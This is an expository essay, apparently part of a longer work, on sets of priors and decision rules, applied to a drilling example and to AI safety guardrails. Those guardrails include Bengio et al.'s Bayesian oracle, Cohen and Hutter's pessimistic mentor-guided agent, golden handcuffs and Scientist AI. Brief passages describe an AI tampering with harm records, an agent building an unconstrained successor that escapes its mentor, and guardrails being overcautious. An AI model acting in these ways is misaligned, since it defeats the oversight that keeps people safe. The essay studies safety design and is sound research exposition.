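Averaging several advisers' priors, or taking the median, hides how far apart the advisers were. The landowner could instead use the whole set of priors to decide. Some philosophers and statisticians recommend this even to a person with no advisers, when the evidence is too limited to favor any one prior. But the choice depends on which priors are included in the set, and a single skewed one can be enough to stop the landowner from drilling.

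### Belief as a set of priors

A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Elga (2010) uses this example in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to explain why many people think that no exact answer, such as 54% or 18%, could be right. They would rather give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

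The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley have defended imprecise probability, the view that a person's state of belief can be a set of probability functions when the evidence doesn't single one out. Elga disagrees with them. They hold that even someone with unlimited computing power and perfect self-knowledge would have no grounds for an exact number, given the same evidence. In robust Bayesian analysis, by contrast, an analyst may build an ε-contamination class around one prior because nobody can state that prior exactly.

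The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of priors to a committee whose members each hold one precise prior and update it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads in half of many tosses, and another knows nothing about the coin. With a single prior each, both may give heads a probability of one half. A set of priors can represent the difference in what they know, because the first person's probability is exactly one half while the second person's can range from 0 to 1.

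The difference can affect what people choose. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function explains both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set of probability functions in which the probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3 explains both, if people pick the bet with the better worst case. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

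A set of priors also preserves agreements that averaging destroys. Suppose two advisers both think X and Y are independent, but one gives each a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Under the average of their priors, X and Y each have a probability of 1/2, but the probability of both is 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

### Four decision rules

With one prior, the landowner picks the action with the highest expected utility. With a set of priors, each action has a range of expected utilities, so the landowner needs another rule. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defines three of the rules below, and Duncan's *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* (2003) uses minimax regret. P is the set of priors, and Eₚ(A) is the expected utility of action A under prior p.

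| Rule | Action A is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | its lowest expected utility, min Eₚ(A), is at least as high as any other action's |
| Minimax regret | its largest regret, max [Eₚ(best) − Eₚ(A)], is at least as low as any other action's |
| E-admissibility | there is a p in P such that Eₚ(A) ≥ Eₚ(B) for every action B |
| Maximality | for every action B, there is a p in P such that Eₚ(A) ≥ Eₚ(B) |

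The minimum and maximum run over all the priors in P, and Eₚ(best) is the expected utility of the best action under p. Regret is the expected utility a person gives up by not choosing that action.

Suppose the landowner's set contains every weight on B from 10⁻⁶, which the records support, to the skewed 0.05.

| | Drill | Don't drill |
|---|---|---|
| Range of expected utility | −49.05 to +0.999 | 0 |
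| Largest regret | 49.05 | 0.999 |
| Best when the weight on B is | below 1/1001 | above 1/1001 |

Γ-maximin and minimax regret both forbid drilling. E-admissibility and maximality permit either action, since each is best under some prior in the set.

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two actions, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose a partner offers to take half the gain or loss from drilling for a fee of 0.1. The landowner does better to drill alone if drilling is worthwhile and not to drill if it isn't. The partnership is therefore never the best of the three actions, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, because the partnership beats drilling alone when the weight on B is 0.05 and beats not drilling when that weight is 10⁻⁶.

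### One prior's veto

If the set contains only the weights that well-informed readers of the records might hold, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, drilling is worth at least 0.9 under every prior and all four rules require it. Adding one prior of 0.05 reverses the result under Γ-maximin and minimax regret, however many priors favor drilling. If the landowner averaged the weights, enough advisers at 10⁻⁶ could outweigh one at 0.05, but under Γ-maximin no number of them could.

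Minimax regret is only slightly more permissive. With two actions, it gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, so the landowner drills as long as the highest weight on B is below about 0.002, twice the break-even weight. Duncan also considers a rule that averages each action's best and worst expected utilities, giving the worst a fixed share. Under that rule, the landowner drills only if that share is below 2%.

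E-admissibility and maximality allow the landowner to drill, but they give no reason to. Even with a bonus of 40 units, worth forty good wells, the expected value of drilling would range from about −9 to +41, and refusing would still be permissible. Defenders of imprecise probability consider this sensible because two options can be too hard to compare without being equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus would settle the choice.

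Adding a second poorly supported story can reverse the choice again. Suppose we add a prior that gives no weight to B and 0.05 to the rescue story, in which drilling relieves a dangerous pressure and gains 1,000. Drilling is worth 50.95 under that prior, so the largest regret from not drilling rises to 50.95. The largest regret from drilling is 49.05, so minimax regret now requires the landowner to drill. Γ-maximin still forbids it, because the worst case for drilling hasn't changed. But if the landowner records the same story as a loss of 1,000 from not drilling, the worst case for not drilling becomes −50, and Γ-maximin requires drilling too.

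The landowner therefore needs a reason to exclude 0.05. Joyce's committee contains the priors that are consistent with the evidence. If "consistent" means only that the evidence doesn't contradict a prior, almost any coherent prior qualifies. If it means that a prior must fit known frequencies, the survey records exclude 0.05, but they would also have corrected a single skewed prior. Without records, the landowner has to argue on other grounds about which priors to admit, as philosophers have done over Pascal's wager.

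### Pascal's wager with a range that includes zero

Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists. All the other outcomes are finite in the usual version, so any positive probability of God's existence gives believing an infinite expected utility. In 2000 the philosopher Alan Hájek objected that an agnostic's probability might be a range from 0 to some higher number. Under the prior of 0, the infinite reward adds nothing to the expected utility of believing. If a secular life would be better than a religious one in a world without God, that prior favors not believing, and the set as a whole no longer requires belief.

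In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva shows that a single prior can release someone from the wager, just as it can stop the landowner from drilling. If every prior in the set gives God's existence a positive probability, Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all favor wagering for God over wagering against. If even one prior gives it zero probability, E-admissibility and maximality also permit wagering against God, provided that a secular life is at least as good as a religious one when there is no God.

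Duncan replies that including 0 is dogmatic, because no evidence can raise a prior of 0. He isn't a believer, but he says a booming voice from above, followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky, would change his mind. With 0 in the set, the lower end of the range would stay at 0 even then. He adds that a person with this range would refuse to pay a penny for a ticket that pays $100 million if God exists.

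Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, also rules out a probability of 0, and concludes that using imprecise instead of precise probabilities makes no difference to the wager for any rational person. She rules out 0 for every contingent proposition, meaning one that could have been true or false. As Neiva explains it, each prior in the set must rank such a proposition above a contradiction and below a logical truth.

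Neiva accepts a requirement like this for a person's initial priors, but not for later ones. Under standard Bayesian updating, someone who learns that it rained gives "it didn't rain" a probability of 0, even though that proposition is contingent. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that many philosophers of religion think God exists necessarily or not at all. If they're right, Rinard's principle about contingent propositions doesn't apply to God's existence.

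Duncan also argues that including 0 wouldn't free most agnostics anyway. Minimax regret still favors belief, because a person who doesn't believe risks an infinite regret. Γ-maximin can favor not believing, but if God punishes nonbelievers, it does so only when

x ≤ (cost of false belief) / (cost of punishment)

Here both losses are finite and measured from the value of a secular life in a world without God. If the loss from punishment is 1,000 times the loss from false belief, x can be at most 1/1000. The landowner's break-even weight of 1/1001 is a ratio of the same kind, and Γ-maximin permits drilling only if no weight in the set exceeds it.

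The landowner can't exclude the skewed prior by calling it dogmatic, because that objection applies only to probabilities that no evidence could change. A weight of 0.05 on a detectable version of B falls readily when tests come back clear. Duncan and Rinard give reasons not to dismiss a hypothesis forever, but the landowner needs a reason to give one less weight.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects to imprecise probability as a whole. He argues that no acceptable account exists of how a person with a set of priors should act. Suppose someone's probabilities for a claim H range from 10% to 80%, and a bookmaker announces that two bets are coming, one right after the other.

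| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Taking both bets brings in $5 whatever happens, so a person who cares only about money shouldn't refuse both. Anyone with a single probability for H would take at least one, because bet A is favorable when that probability is below 60% and bet B is favorable when it is above 40%. Across the range, bet A's expected value runs from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. If the person considers each bet separately, E-admissibility permits refusing A and then refusing B.

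Elga considers stricter rules and rejects them all. One uses the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true is then worth exactly $45, and Elga asks why people who found an exact probability unjustified should accept an exact price. Another lets a choice narrow the range, so that a person who refuses bet A becomes more confident of H and takes bet B. But by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make people more confident of rain.

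A person could also refuse bet A and plan to take bet B. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether or not she was offered bet A first, so he thinks rationality can't require her to take it in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other.

Chandler replies that people who know bet B is coming should take it into account when they evaluate bet A. In his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga accepts that this saves Γ-maximin from his argument. A person who follows that rule and refuses bet A will also refuse bet B, because its worst case is −$7.50, and will end up with nothing. If they take bet A, they will also take bet B, because doing so raises the worst case from −$5 to a certain gain of $5. Someone who foresees this will therefore take bet A.

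E-admissibility is harder to defend this way because it leaves the second choice open. A commenter on Grilo's forum post about Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), suggests taking bet A at the start because that rules out refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele argue more generally in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lack of good decision rules wouldn't show that the beliefs themselves were faulty. Goods that can't be compared cause similar trouble, but few people conclude that all goods are comparable.

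Looking ahead can even lead a cautious landowner to drill. Suppose a quarry will expose the clay next year, and an insurer who trusts the records offers a policy that pays 1,001 if B is true and costs 0.5 if it is false. The worst-case expected value is −49.05 for drilling alone and about −0.5 for the policy alone, so a landowner who applies Γ-maximin to each choice separately refuses both. Together they are worth 1 if B is true and 0.5 if it is false, so a landowner who considers them jointly buys the policy and drills. A landowner with a single prior of 0.05 would buy the policy, because its expected value is about 49.6, but would not drill.

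Elga notes in the errata that Γ-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They then paint over the heads and tails markings. You can bet on the toss, winning 2 units on heads or losing 1 on tails, for an expected gain of 0.5. If you see the coin land with the claim facing up before you bet, it landed heads only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads spreads from one half to anything between 0 and 1. You must then refuse the bet under Γ-maximin. The same happens if the denial faces up. You would therefore pay up to 0.5 not to look, even though looking couldn't harm you.

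### When evidence doesn't narrow the set

Evidence will often bring the priors in a set closer together, but a very wide set may not narrow at all. Let q be a prior's weight on B, and let a and b be the probabilities of a test result if B is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule gives

posterior weight on B = aq / (b + (a − b)q)

The posterior is 0 when q is 0, rises smoothly as q increases, and reaches 1 when q is 1. So a set that contains every weight from 0 to 1 before the test still does afterward. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

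The next table shows how many clear tests it takes before drilling is the better choice under every prior in a set. Each clear test multiplies the odds of "not B" by ten.

| Highest weight on B in the set | Clear tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.9999 | 7 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

Removing 0 and 1, as Rinard's principle requires, isn't enough to prevent inertia. If the set contains every weight strictly between them, some prior will be close enough to 1 to still rule out drilling, however many tests come back clear. The landowner has to choose a maximum weight below 1 and justify it. Walley thought it unsurprising that people who start from complete ignorance learn nothing, and pointed out that sets just short of complete ignorance can lead to reasonable conclusions. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia isn't a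 problem for a large class of imprecise probabilities.

If B is undetectable, tests don't move any prior in the set, so Γ-maximin never permits drilling while 0.05 is in it.

Another proposal is to discard priors under which the evidence was very improbable. This would remove a prior of 0.9999, under which a long run of clear tests is thousands of times less probable than under the records' prior. It wouldn't remove the prior of 0.05, which gives 95% of its weight to the ordinary-well hypothesis. Any run of clear tests is therefore at least 95% as probable under that prior as under one that rules B out.

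Wide sets of priors can lead to worse decisions even when they do narrow. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis had computer programs bet on coins that landed heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Each test consisted of 1,000 games. In each game, the programs saw four new tosses, then either bet on the next one at randomly chosen odds or abstained. One program started with a single flat prior, which treated every possible bias as equally likely. The others started with a set of priors and used nine different decision rules.

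The program with the flat prior earned significantly more on average and avoided overall losses better, and none of the others beat it on any of the coins. The others changed their estimates more slowly, so they bet wrongly or abstained more often while the first program was profiting from small samples. Radzvilas and colleagues note that a narrower set would do better but would represent the initial ignorance less faithfully. Their result counts against very wide sets, but it doesn't favor the landowner's single prior of 0.05 over a set, because the flat prior in the experiment wasn't skewed toward any of the coins and every toss was informative.

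### Missing probability in AIXI

Imprecise probability can also describe the beliefs of AIXI, the idealized agent that the dogmatic prior can trap. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some of them stop producing output. No algorithm can identify these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting it as ignorance instead. AIXI's beliefs then correspond to the set of all probability functions that give each event at least as much probability as AIXI does. These functions differ in how they distribute the missing probability.

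Wyeth and Hutter calculate the value of a policy with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities don't add up to 1. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that AIXI's beliefs give to getting a utility of at least b. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.5, a bad outcome is worth 2 and has a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. One of the two outcomes must occur, so a utility of at least 2 is certain, and the first 2 units count in full. Only the good outcome provides the next 8 units, so they count at 0.5. The integral is 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 6.

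This equals the expected utility when all of the missing probability goes to the bad outcome, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2. Wyeth and Hutter use a known theorem to show that the Choquet integral of a bounded utility is always the lowest expected utility in the set, so choosing by it is Γ-maximin. The table compares it with two other treatments. In its last column, the landowner's beliefs give 10⁻⁶ to B, leave 0.05 missing and give the rest to an ordinary well. (Negative utilities add a second term to the integral, but it still gives the worst case.)

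| Treatment of the missing probability | Two-outcome example | Drilling |
|---|---|---|
| An ending worth 0 | 5.6 | +0.95 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | 6 | −49.05 |
| Shared out in proportion | 7 | +0.999 |

The Choquet integral is sometimes the less cautious option. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a dangerous one gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the ending is death, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous action is worth 2/3. The Choquet integral instead uses the worst possible continuation, which still gives 1 per step because the example contains no lower reward. Always taking the dangerous action is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

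Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives exactly AIXI's usual value when rewards can be 0 but never negative. The worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death. They also prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one for which sufficiently distant events make little difference. If a computer can approximate both such a utility function and the probabilities from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below.

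None of this corrects a bad prior. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that reading missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of distributing it might be better. The probability functions in their set differ only in how they distribute the probability that AIXI's beliefs leave out, and they all keep whatever those beliefs assign. In the earlier example of the dogmatic prior, AIXI gives a probability of at least 10/11 to endless zero reward if it departs from its policy, and so does every function in the set. Since the rewards in that example run from 0 to 1, the Choquet integral leaves AIXI's values unchanged, and AIXI follows the same poor policy.

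## Thresholds on updated probabilities

Under Γ-maximin, one poorly supported prior can stop the landowner from drilling as long as it stays in the set. The landowner could instead update on every test result, keep the hypotheses that are still plausible, and act on the worst of them. Unlike a rule that deletes small probabilities and averages over the rest, this rule allows a single remaining hypothesis to prevent drilling. It has a guarantee against underestimating a danger, though the guarantee depends on the prior. The rule doesn't protect against overestimating a danger.

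### Keeping the plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action an AI system plans to take and rejects it if harm is too likely. The paper compares the problem to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the right theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its estimates of the danger, the other members' estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it adopts the highest estimate, it can't understate the danger. In practice, though, theories aren't equally plausible, and a guardrail that used the highest estimate from any theory would reject almost every action.

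Their rule for leaving some out starts by ranking the hypotheses by posterior probability, with P₁ the highest. For a threshold α between 0 and 1, the guardrail keeps the nth hypothesis if

Pₙ ≥ α × (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ)

Suppose four hypotheses have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.05. The third stays because 0.08 is more than 5% of 0.98, the sum of the first three posteriors. The fourth is removed because 0.02 is less than 5% of 1, the sum of all four. The top hypothesis always stays, however small its posterior. The guardrail's estimate of the harm from an action is then the highest probability of harm that any remaining hypothesis gives that action.

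Let δ be the chance of failure that a person is willing to accept. Bengio and colleagues prove three results, none of which requires the observations to be independent of one another:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.
2. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true hypothesis.
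3. Under the same condition and with the same probability, the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

The second result follows from the first. The sum in the rule can't exceed 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α stays. The third follows because the maximum over a group that includes the true hypothesis is at least as high as the value for that hypothesis.

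### Why the truth rarely sinks

The proof of the first result uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability. This reciprocal rises as the posterior falls. Evidence can raise or lower it, but its expected value after the next piece of evidence is never higher than its current value. Suppose a true hypothesis T and a false rival each start at 0.5, so the reciprocal for T is 2. A test comes back clear with probability 0.9 if T is true and 0.3 if the rival is true.

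| Result | Actual chance | Posterior of T | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Warning | 0.1 | 0.125 | 8 |

The average reciprocal after the test is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, the same as before the test. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If an investor bought at 2 and sold if the price ever reached 200, a chance above 1% of reaching 200 would make the expected proceeds more than 2, so the chance must be 1% or less. A reciprocal of 200 is a posterior of 0.005, which is 0.01 times T's prior.

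The bound is nearly tight. In one of their examples, the first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis and with certainty under its rival, and from then on both predict fair coin tosses. If δ is 0.01 and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.001, there is a 1% chance that the first observation is a 1, which cuts the true hypothesis's posterior to about 0.00001. The posterior then stays there, because every later toss is equally likely under both hypotheses.

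### Choosing α without knowing the truth

With δ at 0.01, a true hypothesis with a prior of 0.5 allows any α below 0.005. If a skewed prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of only 10⁻⁶, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses, and an inequality in the 2024 paper limits how many. The last column applies that limit when the leading hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5.

| Prior on the truth | α must be below | Most hypotheses the guardrail can keep |
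|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | about 140 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | about 1,400 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | about 69 million |

The estimate of harm is a maximum, so adding hypotheses can raise it but never lower it. With 69 million hypotheses, at least one will probably predict disaster from almost anything, and the bound will be correct but too high to be useful.

Choosing α safely requires knowing the prior of the true hypothesis. A person can look up the prior of every hypothesis on the list but doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Using the smallest prior on the list works only if the list is finite. On an infinite list, the priors have no positive minimum because they add up to at most 1.

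A person could also estimate how likely the truth is to have a very low prior and accept a small risk of that, but the estimate comes from the same prior that may be skewed. Someone who has wrongly given 0.999999 to one account of the world and 10⁻⁶ to the truth will calculate only a one-in-a-million chance that they set α too high. No α is low enough if the truth isn't among the accounts being considered.

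Bengio and colleagues also give a version without α, for observations drawn independently from one fixed source. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that hypothesis's estimate of harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, so a rival can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The estimate is then at least as high as the true probability of harm. This replaces the unknown prior with an unknown waiting time, which the prior affects. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and a single rival has the rest, it takes about 20 bits of evidence to make their posteriors equal. The proof also assumes that no two hypotheses make the same predictions about the data, so it doesn't cover the undetectable version of B.

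### The well under the 2024 guardrail

If the ordinary-well hypothesis is true, the landowner's prior gives the truth ample probability, 0.95. Any α below 0.0095 then satisfies the condition for δ = 0.01. But B, at 0.05, is also kept. Drilling is certain to ruin the aquifer if B is true, so the estimated probability of harm is 1. This is a valid upper bound on the real probability, but it rules out drilling.

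How long the ban lasts depends on α. The table uses the seismic test that comes back clear ten times as often when B is false as when B is true.

| α | Clear tests before B drops out |
|---|---|
| 0.009 | 1 |
| 0.0004 | 3 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 |

The first α protects a landowner only if the ordinary hypothesis is true. It permits drilling after one clear test, when the expected utility is still −4.24. The second is low enough for the guarantee to hold even if B is true, and it requires one more test than an expected-utility calculation does. The third also protects against some further danger with a prior of 10⁻⁶. Because the same α applies to every hypothesis, this protection keeps B under consideration for four extra tests. None of these figures depends on the size of the loss, because the guardrail treats harm as binary.

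If B is undetectable, its posterior stays at 0.05 and it never drops out. An α of 0.06 would exclude it at once, but would have the same drawback as a probability threshold that high. Correcting the prior to 10⁻⁶ removes B immediately under either of the first two settings, but under the third, B keeps its veto even with the corrected prior.

Bengio and colleagues call overcaution an open problem, and note that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data while treating harmless actions as harmful. But keeping hypotheses that the data can't refute is sometimes an advantage. Suppose one hypothesis describes when harm occurs and another describes when the records show harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so observations can't show which is right. If an AI system tampered with the records, only the first hypothesis would count that as harmful. With a small enough α,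 the guardrail keeps both hypotheses and can reject even the first attempt at tampering.

One experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes and ends the game if a payout is too high. The payouts depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 hypotheses, and the agent starts by treating them as equally probable. For δ = 0.01, α therefore has to be below 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001, for the guarantee to hold. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent often died, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was one half. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that simply averaged over the posterior. So even with a uniform prior over only 1,024 hypotheses,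 the settings with a strong guarantee let the agent do very little.

### Planning for the worst of the top models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already built an agent around a similar idea. Their agent has a prior over models of its environment and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it keeps models in descending order of posterior probability until their total exceeds a fraction β, and discards the rest. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it kept. They call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic."

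This rule sets a minimum for the group's total weight but not for any one member's, so a dominant model can exclude all the others. If a bad model has a posterior of 0.97 and β is 0.95, the agent keeps only that model. The worst case is then whatever the bad model predicts, and the true model, with the remaining 0.03, has no influence. An ordinary Bayesian would give the true model 3% of the weight. The error can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough. If the dominant model is B, the agent never drills. If the dominant model overlooks a real danger, the 95% pessimist is less cautious than an agent that averages over the models. Raising β to 0.98 would include the true model again.

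Under the landowner's own weights, a small change in β reverses the decision. The ordinary-well hypothesis has a weight of 0.95, which doesn't exceed a β of 0.95, so the agent keeps B too and refuses to drill. If β is 0.94, the agent drops B and drills.

### What the mentor adds

A pessimistic agent avoids anything unfamiliar, so Cohen and Hutter also rely on a mentor who can act in its place. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The agent also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

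This can release an agent from the dogmatic prior. In the example where ε is 0.1, AIXI follows a policy worth 0.2 because it gives a weight of 10/11 to endless zero reward after any departure. Suppose the agent expects its mentor to depart and earn 1 in an ordinary environment. It has a 1 in 11 chance of drawing such an environment. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, one of the options the paper suggests, there is a 0.4 chance that the margin is less than 0.8, the difference between the mentor's value and the policy's. The agent then asks about 3.6% of the time, and will almost certainly ask within a few hundred steps. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always above some small positive number, so the mentor's first reward after departing rules out endless zero reward.

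The landowner would wait longer under this rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, having no well is worth about 0.999 and a working well is worth 1. Even when the landowner draws the ordinary hypothesis, drilling can improve the outcome by only 0.001, and the random margin is rarely that small. A landowner who reconsidered every day would call the driller about once every six years. This rule accounts for the size of the loss, whereas Thompson sampling had the landowner drill 95% of the time however large the loss was.

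Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of its asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is not too hard to recognize by computer, the agent never causes E before the mentor does, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model. The constant c comes from a twin of the true model, which makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The twin's prior weight is c × w. As long as the agent keeps the twin in its group, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance or know that it is bad.

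If E is "someone drills here," the twin is the undetectable version of B. The same hypothesis traps the landowner and makes the pessimist safe, and the theorem works for harmless events as well as disastrous ones. The guarantee also weakens as the prior gives the truth less weight. If that weight, w, is 0.5 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.99995. If w is 10⁻⁶, β has to be at least 0.9999999999, which requires a larger group of models.

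Cohen and Hutter think the factor w is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could take all the early steps and the agent could use the resulting posterior as its new prior. That would raise the true model's weight relative to models that predict the mentor's experience badly, but not relative to the twin, which predicts everything equally well until someone causes E.

### Golden handcuffs

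*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with an ordinary average. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent accustomed to good rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new and could lose a great deal. Like AIXI, it maximizes expected reward, but it hands control to a mentor whenever the best expected value available falls to −1 or below.

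The new safety guarantee doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. It applies to agents with a universal prior of Solomonoff's kind, in which every environment has twins that switch to a reward of −L when some simple event first occurs. Together the twins hold at least a certain share of the probability, set by how simple the event is, whichever environment is the true one. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, the agent never causes it before a mentor does, provided that

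L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a fixed constant C. The choice of universal machine still matters, because C depends on the length of a program written for that machine.

The performance guarantee still depends on the true environment's prior weight, but only through the logarithm of its reciprocal. Lowering that weight from 0.5 to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 500,000, multiplies the affected terms by only about 20. Ebtekar and Cohen also allow several mentors and give a rate of convergence, both of which the 2020 paper lacked. The agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

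A skewed prior also affects this agent's exploration less. Besides the safety trigger, a mentor takes over at random times, with a probability of 1/t^(1/3) at step t, or one in ten at step 1,000, regardless of the agent's beliefs. A landowner who followed this schedule would hand the site to the driller fairly soon, whatever weight B had, and would depend entirely on the driller's judgment about whether to drill.

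Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it can't take some harmless actions, including any that need more skill than its mentors have. No computer can run the agent exactly. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Returning to the average

Work on Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, has also moved away from the worst case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases the system on a posterior that favors theories that are simple and fit the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to approximate such a posterior and use the predictor's own estimate of harm as the guardrail. The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing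 it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set amount compared with staying silent.

Each hypothesis counts in proportion to its weight, so none automatically blocks an action. Suppose the aquifer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin even if nobody drills. If hypothesis B has a weight of 10⁻⁶, drilling multiplies the odds of ruin by about 1.1, and a reasonable guardrail would allow it. The same guardrail would block drilling if B had a weight of 0.05, because the odds would then rise by a factor of about 5,300.

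The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor, one that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so it can't detect errors in the posterior itself. The paper states that a bad prior can distort the posterior, and that its theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. It calls for a broad and neutral prior, such as one that favors short descriptions, but the length of a description of B depends on the language.
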